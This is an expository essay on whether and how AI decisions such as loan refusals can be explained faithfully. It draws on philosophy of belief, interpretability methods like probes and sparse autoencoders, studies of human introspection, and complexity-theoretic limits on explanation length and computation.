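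A network can spread several facts over the same neurons and still keep them separable. Suppose a lender's network has two neurons in its middle layer. A high income adds 1 to both, written (1, 1), and a clean payment record adds (1, −1), so an applicant with both produces (2, 0). Neither neuron stands for income or for payments, but subtracting (1, 1) removes only the income. The next layer can still recover the payment record by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 2 both before and after the income is removed. Only experiments can show whether trained networks work this way, and some experiments on language models suggest that they partly do.

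Other critics identified a belief with the pattern of activity in the hidden units, which differs for each sentence. When the original network processes "Dogs have fur", the pattern is (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last longer than these patterns. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, but a pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence. A belief might instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, as sugar is soluble even when it is dry. But all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way for one to be active while another is inactive.

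This objection is stronger against a theory of memory than against an explanation of a single decision. Explaining why a network refused a loan requires knowing what it represented during that run. The two-neuron example shows that one pattern of activity can hold several such representations, and that a researcher can change each one without disturbing the others. The objection still applies to general knowledge stored in the weights. An engineer might establish that the network represented a missed payment and lowered the applicant's score because of it, but find no separate place where it stores the belief that people who miss payments tend to default.

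### Beliefs without inner parts

Some philosophers think looking for separate parts was a mistake. Bogdan (2015) argues that commonsense psychology is a practice for gathering and sharing information about other people, and that it doesn't assume any particular design of the mind. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes a comparison with physics, arguing that we shouldn't conclude there are no tables and chairs just because quantum theory fails to vindicate our ordinary belief in them.

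Daniel Dennett worked out a view of this kind in detail. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do: from its physics (the physical stance), from what its parts are for (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent (the intentional stance). Someone taking the intentional stance works out what the thing ought to believe and want given its situation, then predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, if this method reliably predicts much of the thing's behaviour, the thing has those beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it. Davidson's later work on interpretation also starts from behaviour. His interpreter assigns beliefs, desires and meanings together, in whatever way makes best sense of what a person says and does.

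On these views, a network can easily have beliefs, but they are hard to check. Dennett tells of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was accurate and useful to opponents, although nothing in the program stated this rule. Since no part of the program holds the belief, nobody can test for it by changing that part and watching whether the moves change. An engineer who wanted to stop the program from bringing its queen out early would have to look at the rules that produce those moves.

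Behaviour also doesn't settle Alice's case. An interpreter could see whether she comes in on days when the assistant is away, but what she does on those days doesn't show what moved her today. A pattern in behaviour can support a reason-based account that predicts well, but to establish that the account is faithful, someone has to examine the internal process behind the behaviour.

### Chalmers's log of thoughts

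Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes working out what an AI system believes and what it aims at. Researchers would start from the full set of computational facts about the system, including its weights, activations and training history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. A system that recorded the results over time would be a *thought log*. In his chess example, the log lists the goal of winning, a judgment with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

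Each entry in the log has to include both a proposition and the system's attitude toward it, because a list of active concepts can mislead badly. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a whole proposition can leave the attitude unclear. A lender's system might represent that members of some group are often denied loans because it believes this, or because it has this as a goal. The log can't be complete, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, or only the most significant ones.

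An ideal log would also include what he calls reason logging, which links an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a substantial role in forming it. In the chess example, it would link the 0.8 judgment to the goal of moving the queen. Mechanism logging would add the internal parts responsible for each entry. With both, the log would give the system's reasons and the mechanistic evidence for them.

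Parts of this exist already. A probe is a small program that learns to read a fact off a network's activations. Researchers trained probes on a network that played the board game Othello, and the probes could detect whether there was a black tile on square e4. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe read "white", the network's moves changed to suit a white tile. This is close to what Ramsey and colleagues couldn't find in their own network, a state with a definite content that affects what the network does. But each fact needs its own probe, and training one requires knowing the right answers, which are much harder to get for the world than for a board game. A later method reads names and countries separately and then detects which belong together, so it can report that Greg lives in Italy, but it works only for the kinds of sentence its designers prepared for.

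Causal tracing is a method for finding where a model stores a fact. Researchers disrupt a language model's processing of "The Eiffel Tower is in …" and restore parts of it until the answer "Paris" comes back. They then retrained the layer they had found, which made the model say that the tower was in Rome and advise people to fly there to see it. But the model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called …" with the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would give that answer too, so the researchers changed something narrower than that belief.

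A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-encodes a model's activations so that only a few units are active at a time. It produces a list of concepts that nobody has to choose in advance. The largest one applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at once. Just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning, and one responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. However, a list that contains "Australia" and "hot" doesn't show whether the model takes Australia to be hot. A chain of thought contains whole sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities, but it can be an inaccurate account of what happened inside the model and leave much of it out.

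Chalmers also points out that most of these methods don't yet apply to attitudes such as goals. Probes and causal tracing apply to something like belief, and he sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals. He expects the programme to take decades. Even a perfect list of entries wouldn't settle which desire Alice acted on, because it would contain both. Only the links could settle that, and they can exist only if one state can have an effect while another has none. Reason logging therefore works only for systems unlike the one that Ramsey and colleagues described.

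Many people object that machines have no beliefs because they have no minds. Chalmers avoids the dispute by allowing "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70. Attitudes of this kind are enough to explain a decision to a refused applicant. She needs to know what the system took to be true about her and what it was trying to achieve, but not whether it was conscious of either.

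### How well people know their own reasons

These demands may seem excessive for machines if people can't meet them either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known study, researchers posing as market surveyors asked passers-by to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* reports that people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* cites experiments in which people picking pens or chairs favoured the middle instead.

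In another of the studies, students memorised pairs of words and then answered a seemingly unrelated question. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across several such pairs, memorising the words doubled the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Students tended to explain their answers by features of the product, for example that Tide was the best-known brand.

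Nisbett and Wilson also described an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Students judged a job applicant from a file in which the researchers had varied details such as her looks and grades. The students then said how much each detail had influenced them. Except when they explained their judgments of her intelligence, their reports were mostly inaccurate, and the reports closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had never seen the file. Such explanations are almost useless by the standard of counterfactual simulatability, because listeners would have guessed the same without them.

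*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the usual readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A similar defense of the shoppers is that a woman who said she chose a pair because it looked the best may have been right. On Davidson's analysis, she gave a real reason, since she wanted the best pair and believed this was it. She was wrong about what caused that belief.

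That defence doesn't work for an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005), who showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, they then handed over a photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. On three of these, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed at the time in about 13% of the switched trials, and in no more than 26% even counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Many of the rest gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One participant mentioned liking earrings, which can't have caused his choice because the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. These were quick choices with nothing at stake, and people may know more about why they bought a house. Still, a fluent and sincere explanation is weak evidence that the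 reason given produced the decision.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use such evidence to argue that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. Nobody asks judges to describe what happened in their brains, even though the reasons they give may not match it. Since people justify actions at the level of the intentional stance, Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of machine decisions to take the same form. An insurer could tell a driver which factors counted for and against her, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she drove no more than 700 miles a month. They think the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They suspect that people demand more of machines because they overestimate how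 transparent humans are. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues reached a similar view.

They are right about the form, and the Court of Justice took a similar view of complex formulas. But a machine's reasons may still need more checking than a person's.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that opaque machines may be as transparent as people but argues that they should still face a higher standard because they are opaque in a different way. The hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and much the same in everyone, and people have long experience of where they lead, whereas those in AI systems vary with the data, design and goals, and change quickly. A prejudiced loan officer is likely to be prejudiced in familiar ways, but a network, like the one that refused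 everybody from a small district, could discriminate in a new way that is masked by an acceptable-sounding reason. Hill treats this as a matter of degree, so his argument would be weaker for a system that stayed the same for decades and built up a record.

Other critics point out that an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims can be true and still leave out what matters. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led its flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. It would be accurate to say that the software believed the nose was too high and wanted to lower it, but investigators needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor.

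I think the best reply is that machines allow checks that people don't. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not that it decided any one woman's choice, because they couldn't wipe her memory, move the stockings and have her choose again. An auditor with access to a lender's network can rerun the same application with one fact changed, and can also change the network's internal state. People can't be tested this way, but that is a poor reason not to test machines. The applicant can still get her explanation in ordinary terms, as Zerilli and colleagues recommend, while someone else checks it against the mechanism.

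### What would make a machine's reasons definite

Suppose a network refuses a loan applicant, and its makers say that it believed she had missed two payments and was aiming to avoid a default. For this claim to be definitely true or false, the network must have a state that represents her missed payments and is separable from its other states. Engineers should be able to change that state from two missed payments to one without changing the state for her years of employment. A lookup table would fail this test even if it gave the same decisions as the lender's rule, because each row represents a whole applicant.

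People must also be able to identify what the state represents. Chalmers describes two kinds of evidence for this, which are what the state correlates with in the world and what the system uses it for. Correlation alone can mislead. If most people who miss payments live in one district, a state that seems to represent missed payments may actually represent the address. To check, engineers would have to test applicants who live in the district but haven't missed payments, or who have missed payments but live elsewhere. They would also have to identify the aim. If a state encodes the aim of avoiding defaults, replacing it with the aim of earning the most interest should shift decisions about many applicants in a predictable direction.

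Finally, the state has to cause the output in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused him to loosen his grip, but he didn't do it for a reason. In a network, a large enough disturbance almost anywhere will change the output, so a changed output is weak evidence on its own. After engineers reset the state to represent one missed payment, the network should treat the applicant as it treats people who really have missed one. If either of two states would have been enough to cause the refusal, the engineers also need to find out which one the network used.

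The lender's written rule meets these conditions, provided that the aim is the lender's. A trained network might meet them for some decisions and not others, or for what it registers about an applicant but not for what it has learned about applicants in general. The conditions also don't limit how many states a decision may depend on. A refusal that depended on 10,000 separate and identifiable states would have definite reasons, but the applicant would need most of a day to read them.

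## How short a faithful explanation can be

A refusal that depends on 10,000 separate states could still have a short explanation if the states follow a pattern. For example, if they all represent missed payments, one phrase covers them. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, measures how far patterns can shorten a description.

A string of a million binary digits that repeats 110 over and over has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. If the string instead records a million tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one in a thousand of those strings can be printed by a program more than ten digits shorter than the string. A short program can compute the first million binary digits of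 pi, even though they look like coin tosses.

The conditional complexity C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Suppose x is a list of a thousand loan applications and y is the lender's thousand decisions. A program that contains the lender's scoring rule can compute the decisions from x, even if they look random, so C(y|x) is at most the length of that program.

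### A lower bound on length

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, use this measure to prove a limit resembling the one Yampolskiy argued for informally. According to their theorem, four things can't all hold at once: the right outputs are complex, the system performs well, its explanation is short enough for people to follow, and the explanation is completely faithful. By "completely faithful" they mean that a fixed program can read the explanation and compute from it, to any precision, the probability of every output the system might give. For every system, input x and output y, they prove that

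−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here Q(y|x) is the probability that the system responds to x with y. The first term, −log Q(y|x), is the log loss. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 bit if the system gives y a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if it gives y 1/8. A good system gives the right outputs high probabilities, so its loss is low. The explanation is e, its length in characters is |e|, and L is the maximum number of bits per character (7 for ASCII, the basic English character set). The constant c is the same for every system, input and output.

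The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed message. Suppose a sender wants to transmit y to a receiver who already has x. She first sends the explanation, which takes at most L|e| bits. The receiver runs the fixed program on it and gets the probability of every possible output. Both can now divide a line of length 1 into segments, one for each output, with each segment's length equal to that output's probability. To identify y, the sender transmits enough binary digits to pick out a point inside y's segment. A segment of length 1/8 takes about three digits, plus a few extra, and in general the number of digits is close to the log loss.

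The receiver can now recover y, so the message works as a program that produces y from x. It can't be shorter than the shortest such program, whose length is C(y|x). The term 2 log(L|e| + 1) covers the digits that mark where the explanation ends, and c covers the fixed decoding procedure.

Suppose an output has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits, the system's log loss on it is 900,000 bits, and L is 7. If we ignore c, the explanation has to supply the missing 100,000 bits, which takes about 14,000 characters. If the loss is 990,000 bits, only 10,000 bits are missing, and about 1,400 characters are enough. At the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang cite, 238 words a minute, the longer explanation would take about ten minutes to read and the shorter one about a minute. Both are short compared with the output, which would fill at least 143,000 characters.

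Ignoring c isn't always safe. It is negative, and its size depends on the length of the program that reads the explanations. That program can be very short if the explanations are in a minimal programming language. A program that could read plain English would have to contain thousands of words and the rules for combining them. If it were even 100,000 bits long, or about 12 kilobytes, it would cancel the whole requirement of 14,000 characters. Similarly, the more human readers already know, the less an explanation has to contain.

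### The gap between complexity and loss

A complex output can have a short explanation, because the bound on the explanation's length depends on how far the complexity exceeds the loss. Suppose a system must produce a million fresh coin tosses. Each output has a complexity of about a million bits, but nobody can predict the tosses, so the loss is also a million bits. The gap is about zero, and the line "each digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability" is a completely faithful explanation. Now suppose the right output is always the same record of a million tosses, and the system has memorised it. The loss is zero, the gap is a million bits, and the explanation needs about 143,000 characters.

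The memorised string is essentially the example in Suzuki and Wang's Proposition 7. They include it to answer the worry that a good system's loss might always be close to the complexity of its outputs, in which case the theorem would imply nothing about explanations. They prove that for any number *n* there is a task whose outputs have an average complexity at least *n* bits higher than the task's entropy, the lowest average loss any system could achieve. The task in their proof has one possible input, which is empty, and one right answer, a string that no short program can print.

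This shows that large gaps are possible, but not that translation or conversation has one. Most real tasks lie between the two examples. When a chatbot names the capital of Australia, its wording is partly random, and the loss accounts for that randomness. But it can't produce "Canberra" reliably unless it has stored the fact. The gap comes from the information a system has to store. For a system with the lowest possible loss, the average gap can't be much larger than the length of the shortest program that computes the right probabilities, because that program would itself be a completely faithful explanation.

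Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that if a short program could do the task, their result "would not be a problem". They hypothesize that no short program can do the tasks of large AI systems, citing the fact that nobody could generate text well enough before large language models. That is decent evidence that short programs are hard to find, but weaker evidence that none exists. They add that calculation can't confirm the hypothesis, since the complexity of a real task is practically impossible to compute.

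The theorem also sets only a low minimum length for an explanation of a single short output. A program can always print y by quoting it, so the gap can't be much larger than the output itself. A loan decision is one bit, approve or refuse, so the bound sets no particular minimum length for its explanation. For a 500-word chatbot answer, the minimum is at most about 500 words.

The theorem is more restrictive for explanations of a whole system. Suzuki and Wang note that such an explanation can't be shorter, apart from a constant, than the one for any single input. We can get a stronger result by treating a long list of questions as one input. Suppose a system knows the ten-digit telephone numbers of a million people, and the numbers follow no pattern. Each number contains about 33 bits, or 33 million bits for the whole list, so a completely faithful explanation of the system needs about 4.7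 million characters. The constant c doesn't grow with the list, so it matters less as the list gets longer. Similarly, any text that fully specifies the behaviour of a language model that has learned millions of unrelated facts has to contain those facts in some form. But someone who asks why the system gave a particular number for her neighbour doesn't need an explanation that includes all the other numbers.

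### Copies and reasons

A completely faithful explanation in this sense is closer to a copy of the system than to a reason for what it did. Suzuki and Wang count a model's published code and weights as such an explanation. A small language model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night could get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take about 14 years.

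This definition of complete faithfulness is both too loose and too strict for someone who wants reasons. If a lender's system always gives the same decision for the same application, the sentence "The system refuses this application" is completely faithful because it gives the probability of each outcome as 0 or 1, but it gives no reason. A chatbot may recommend a hotel in Lisbon because the user asked for a view of the river. This explanation can be faithful in the ordinary sense, and it can be tested by changing the request. But it isn't completely faithful, because it doesn't give the probability of every hotel and every possible wording of the answer.

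Suzuki and Wang point out that adding a system's internal states to its output extends the theorem to those states. This makes the bound more demanding, since even a one-bit decision would then come with a long string of numbers. But the explanation would have to reproduce the whole string, including numbers that had no effect on the decision.

Suzuki and Wang advise giving up on completely faithful explanations in most applications and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. They also want the people who write rules for AI systems to assume that explanations will never be completely faithful. The alternative is to use a simpler model and accept worse performance. The advice is sensible, but the theorem doesn't show how much a partial explanation may leave out, because it covers only complete faithfulness. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on partly faithful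 explanations to future work.

### How wrong a simpler explanation has to be

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) examines how much error simplification brings. It treats both the AI system and its explanation as functions from inputs to outputs, and measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao's complexity gap theorem states that any explanation significantly simpler than the system must give a different output for at least one input. This follows because an explanation that agreed with the system on every input would be the same function, so its short program would also compute the system's outputs, and the system would be no more complex than the explanation.

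Complexity in this theorem is a property of the system's behaviour and may have little to do with its size. The million-weight network that made the same decisions as the lender's scoring rule is, in this sense, no more complex than the rule, so the rule is a short, error-free explanation of the network's behaviour. Nobody can tell from a network's size alone how much an explanation of its behaviour has to leave out.

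The theorem also guarantees only one error, so a simple explanation could still be right about every input but one in a billion. Rao gets a stronger result for functions whose outputs are random. Suppose a system answers yes or no to each of the roughly one million combinations of 20 yes-or-no facts, and a coin toss decided each answer. His proof shows that any explanation of up to about 189,000 bits will almost certainly be wrong about at least a quarter of the combinations. Rao claims the same bound even for explanations nearly as long as the full table of answers, which can't be right, because an explanation that listed three-quarters of the table and guessed the rest would be wrong about only one combination in eight.

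Trained networks aren't random functions, because they learn from data that have patterns. Rao suggests that complex AI systems may still behave like random functions on some inputs. This is possible, but it would need evidence from actual systems.

Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate as the inputs change. We can explain such a function by dividing each input's range into, say, ten parts and recording one output for each combination. Two inputs give 100 combinations, ten give 10 billion, and 100 give 10^100, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Rao concludes that models with many inputs are particularly difficult to explain, because the complexity of a reasonably accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

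The calculation shows that an explanation of this length is enough, but not that every function needs one. For example, a scoring rule with 100 inputs is smooth before the lender applies the cut-off, and it fits on a page. Rao also gives a lower bound meant to show that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but the bound grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Nor can the bound hold for every smooth function, because a function that always gives the same output has a short and perfect explanation.

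Some smooth functions do need enormous explanations. One example has a small bump in the middle of each combination's region, pointing up or down at random. An explanation whose error is smaller than the height of a bump has to get every direction right, which generally takes about one bit per region. So whether a model with many inputs needs a long explanation depends on whether its behaviour is more like the bumps or the scoring rule.

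Rao also argues that explanations of a model's behaviour in a limited region can be much simpler and still accurate there. But he concludes that no system of regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error all at once. The complexity gap theorem alone doesn't support this, since the error it guarantees could be as small as one in a billion, which most people would call negligible.

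### Whether an explanation may be false

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected that post hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation always agreed with the original model, she argued, people could use the explanation and wouldn't need the model. This is a good argument against a simplified model meant to stand in for the original on every input. If a short formula gives the same decisions as a network with a million weights, a lender should probably use the formula.

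But an explanation can be shorter than a model without being wrong, because it can leave cases out. A sufficient reason is right about every applicant it covers, but it doesn't cover everyone, so the lender can't replace the network with it. Rao's theorem doesn't apply to such explanations, because it only concerns those that give an output for every input.

Many popular methods do produce a complete stand-in, though usually one meant for a small region of inputs. LIME, the main example in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022), makes many altered versions of an input, runs the original model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more influence to the versions closest to the original input. Like the lender's rule, a linear model gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the contributions. LIME reports the features with the largest weights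 as the most important. It helped researchers discover that a program for telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the pictures.

Fleisher reconstructs the objection of Rudin and other critics as an argument with three premises: the explanation model computes a different function from the original model, it doesn't always give the same outputs, and a model with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding. He accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientists gain understanding from models with the same faults.

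One of his examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It treats the molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and don't attract each other, though no such molecules exist. The van der Waals equation, which adds terms for the interactions between molecules, is more accurate but harder to use, and students who learn the simpler law still understand something about gases. To explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood, biologists use an even less realistic model, which assumes that bats reproduce asexually and that there are infinitely many of them.

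Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. According to Fleisher, they help people understand a complex system by making the model simple enough to grasp, marking factors that make no difference, and drawing attention to one causal pattern among many. He argues that LIME's linear models can do the same, so people can still learn which features affected a network's decision despite a false assumption about how the network calculates.

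Fleisher is right that false assumptions don't make an explanation worthless, but the gas law has an advantage that LIME's models often lack. As he notes, scientists understand well when the law is accurate enough. LIME's users know how well the linear model matches the network on the altered inputs they tried, and a poor match is a warning, but they know much less about other inputs. A linear model can also hide the feature that decided the case.

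Suppose a bank's network flags a payment whenever the card and the shop are from different countries, and the only countries are France and Spain. It flags a French card in a Spanish shop. Changing only one of the countries clears the payment, but changing both gets it flagged again. A linear model fitted equally to all four combinations gives both countries a weight of zero. LIME counts inputs close to the original more heavily, which would give the countries some weight, but how much depends on a setting that someone has to choose. A weight of zero would be a mere distortion by Fleisher's standard, because it implies that a country made no difference when changing it would have reversed the decision.

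Philosophers disagree about how much falsehood an explanation may contain. Andrés Páez (2019) thought many machine-learning models make it impossible to meet the condition that explanations must be true, so he proposed relaxing it and focusing on whether people come to understand the model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) calls for "bounded factivity", meaning that an explanation should be true within limits that its users state openly and test. Oh compares post hoc methods to human experts, whose judgments people accept because those judgments have proved reliable, even though the experts' explanations are often reconstructions. But he excludes methods that do no better than chance, citing research by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that found this problem in many popular ones.

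Oh's defence works best in science, the field he wrote it for. If a post hoc method suggests that a diagnostic model relies on some biological mechanism, researchers can test whether the mechanism exists, and a wrong suggestion wastes an experiment. He explicitly excludes generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots. A refused loan applicant also has no experiment to run, so if her explanation is wrong, she may spend a year paying off a debt that had no effect on the decision.

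Fleisher holds explanations for people like her to a stricter standard. If the lender says it refused her because her income was too low, he writes, then her income must really have driven the decision. This standard is consistent with his defence of idealisation because they apply to different parts of an explanation. The lender does her no harm by describing the network as adding up points when it actually does something far more complicated. But if the lender also tells her that an income one band higher would have got her the loan, that has to be true of the network itself.

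## How hard an explanation is to compute

Checking that claim takes only one more run of the network, with the higher income. Finding the smallest set of facts that guaranteed she would be refused can take far more work, even if that set fits into one short sentence.

A lender might approve loans by the rule "(a and b) or c", where *a* means the applicant has a steady job, *b* a clean payment record and *c* a guarantor, who promises to repay if the applicant doesn't. One applicant has the job and the record but no guarantor, so the lender approves her loan. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we hold some of her facts fixed, try every combination of the others, and see whether the lender always approves. Her job alone isn't enough, because the lender would refuse someone with a job but neither a clean record nor a guarantor. Her record alone isn't enough either, and neither is her lack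 of a guarantor, whether alone or combined with one of the other two facts. The job and the record together lead to approval with or without a guarantor, so they are the smallest sufficient reason.

Three facts have eight combinations, and each further fact doubles the number. Twenty facts have about a million combinations, and 100 have about 10^30. A computer that checks a billion combinations per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all for 100 facts. Proving a reason by checking every combination isn't much faster when the reason is short. If the reason consists of two facts out of 100, the computer still has to go through all the combinations of the other 98.

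The number of inputs makes this search slow. Even if a network has a trillion weights, engineers could run it on all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 yes-or-no facts, store the results, and look up the smallest sufficient reason for any applicant. They couldn't do this for a network that reads a page of text.

### How the architecture changes the problem

For some systems, there are much faster methods than trying every case. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues compared three kinds of system with yes-or-no inputs: linear classifiers, decision diagrams and ordinary layered neural networks. Linear classifiers work like the lender's scoring rule. Decision diagrams, which include decision trees, are charts of yes-or-no questions in which no path to a decision repeats a question.

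| Task | Linear classifier | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest change that flips the output | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a refutation. For example, one refused applicant with a steady job and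 a clean record would show that those two facts don't guarantee approval.

Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a neural network combines both difficulties. It requires picking the right set of facts from a huge number of candidates, then showing that no combination of the remaining facts changes the output. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems with this structure. Researchers believe the hardest of these problems would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly.

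The lender's scoring rule shows why explanations of linear classifiers are easy to compute. The applicant in band 4, with one missed payment and one year in her job, scored 6 and needed 5, so she could lose one point and still pass. Suppose the lender counts at most four missed payments. Her score would drop by eight points if her income were at its worst value, nine if her payment record were, and one if her years of work were. Only the years can be left out, so her income and payment record are the smallest sufficient reason. With 100 facts, a computer would sort the 100 possible drops and leave out facts, smallest drop first, until leaving out another could make the applicant fail.

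Decision trees also make it easy to find a sufficient reason, because the answers along the path to a decision always provide one, though it may not be the smallest. Suppose a tree for "(a and b) or c" checks whether an applicant has a job (a), then a good payment record (b), and only checks for a guarantor (c) if either is missing. An applicant with all three is approved after two checks, although the guarantor alone would have been enough. Finding the smallest reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people often treat as the standard example of a readable system.

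Explanations of neural networks are harder to compute because the networks can imitate any logical circuit. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, then subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it acts as an "and" gate. Other neurons can compute "or" and "not". Someone could therefore build any logic puzzle into a network, and a general method for explaining networks would have to solve the puzzle.

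Barceló and colleagues propose calling one kind of system more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it, though they don't claim that this is the right definition. The ranking depends on the question. For instance, calculating what share of all possible applicants with a clean record would get a loan is fast for a decision diagram, but doing so exactly for a linear classifier is believed to be even harder than the Σ₂ᵖ problems. Depth also matters, since under a standard assumption, and for networks whose weights have few digits, the smallest change is harder to find with 36 layers than with six.

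### Worst cases and actual systems

These results describe how the work grows in the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. They don't show any particular trained network is hard to explain. Networks aren't usually trained to encode logic puzzles, and one that learned something like the lender's rule might have sufficient reasons that are easy to find. But a company can't promise that every network it trains will be that easy to explain.

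Settling for a slightly weaker explanation doesn't make the computation much easier. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, review results on explanations that describe how the input could have been different, and prove that under certain assumptions these are hard even to approximate. Accepting a reason that fixes the output with high probability instead of certainty doesn't always help either. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that for decision trees, finding such a reason with no superfluous facts is NP-hard, while the version that requires certainty takes polynomial time.

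However, a refused applicant may not need the smallest change. Any change she could make that would get her the loan is useful, even if the lender can't prove that nothing easier would have worked. One run of the model is enough to confirm that such a change works, but not to confirm a sufficient reason, which must hold for every combination of the other facts.

Engineers can get these guarantees from verifiers, programs that prove statements about all the inputs in a given range. A common method starts with all the facts and tests them one at a time, dropping a fact if the verifier proves that the rest are still sufficient. Suppose an applicant has a job, a clean record and a guarantor. If the method tests the guarantor first, it keeps the job and the record, but if it tests the job first, it keeps only the guarantor. The first reason is twice as long as the second, though neither contains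 a superfluous fact.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) showed that the smallest reason is much easier to find in a different architecture, the neural additive model. Each fact goes through its own small network, and the model adds up the results. This resembles the lender's rule, except that income can contribute along any curve instead of adding two points per band. The algorithm uses a verifier to work out how far each fact's contribution could fall, ranks the facts, and then repeatedly halves the range of possibilities to find how many facts it can leave out. After the ranking, 100 facts need only about seven checks, whereas the number of checks for a general network may grow exponentially with the number of facts. In experiments, the algorithm was also faster than existing ones that drop facts one at a time, and it found smaller reasons.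 The guarantees usually cover only inputs within a chosen distance of the original, so they may not hold for an applicant whose circumstances are very different.

But facts can't interact in a purely additive model, so it can't learn that a large debt matters only when income is low. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) considers models in which each small network can take several facts. It proves that finding an explanation then becomes as hard as for general networks, even if the number of facts per small network never exceeds a certain constant. The search is manageable if the groups of facts overlap only a little, or under a stricter test that uses the worst case for a missing fact in each small network separately, even if those cases contradict each other.

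Suppose two small networks take the same fact as input. They contribute −2 and 3 if it is false, and 3 and −2 if it is true. The total is 1 either way, so an ordinary sufficient reason can omit the fact. The stricter test adds each network's lowest contribution, even though the two never occur together, and gets −4, so it keeps the fact. Its reasons are always correct but sometimes longer than necessary. Still, on nine benchmarks, the methods produced much smaller explanations than earlier algorithms, for models that were considerably more accurate than purely additive ones. How hard it is to compute explanations for a system therefore depends partly on how its designers build it.

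### Scores for each input

Companies often skip the search and use attribution methods, which give each input a score for its contribution to the output. Two popular ones, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the case at hand with a baseline, such as typical applicants or an all-black image. Both satisfy two conditions. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output on the baseline. And if the model just adds up a separate function of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

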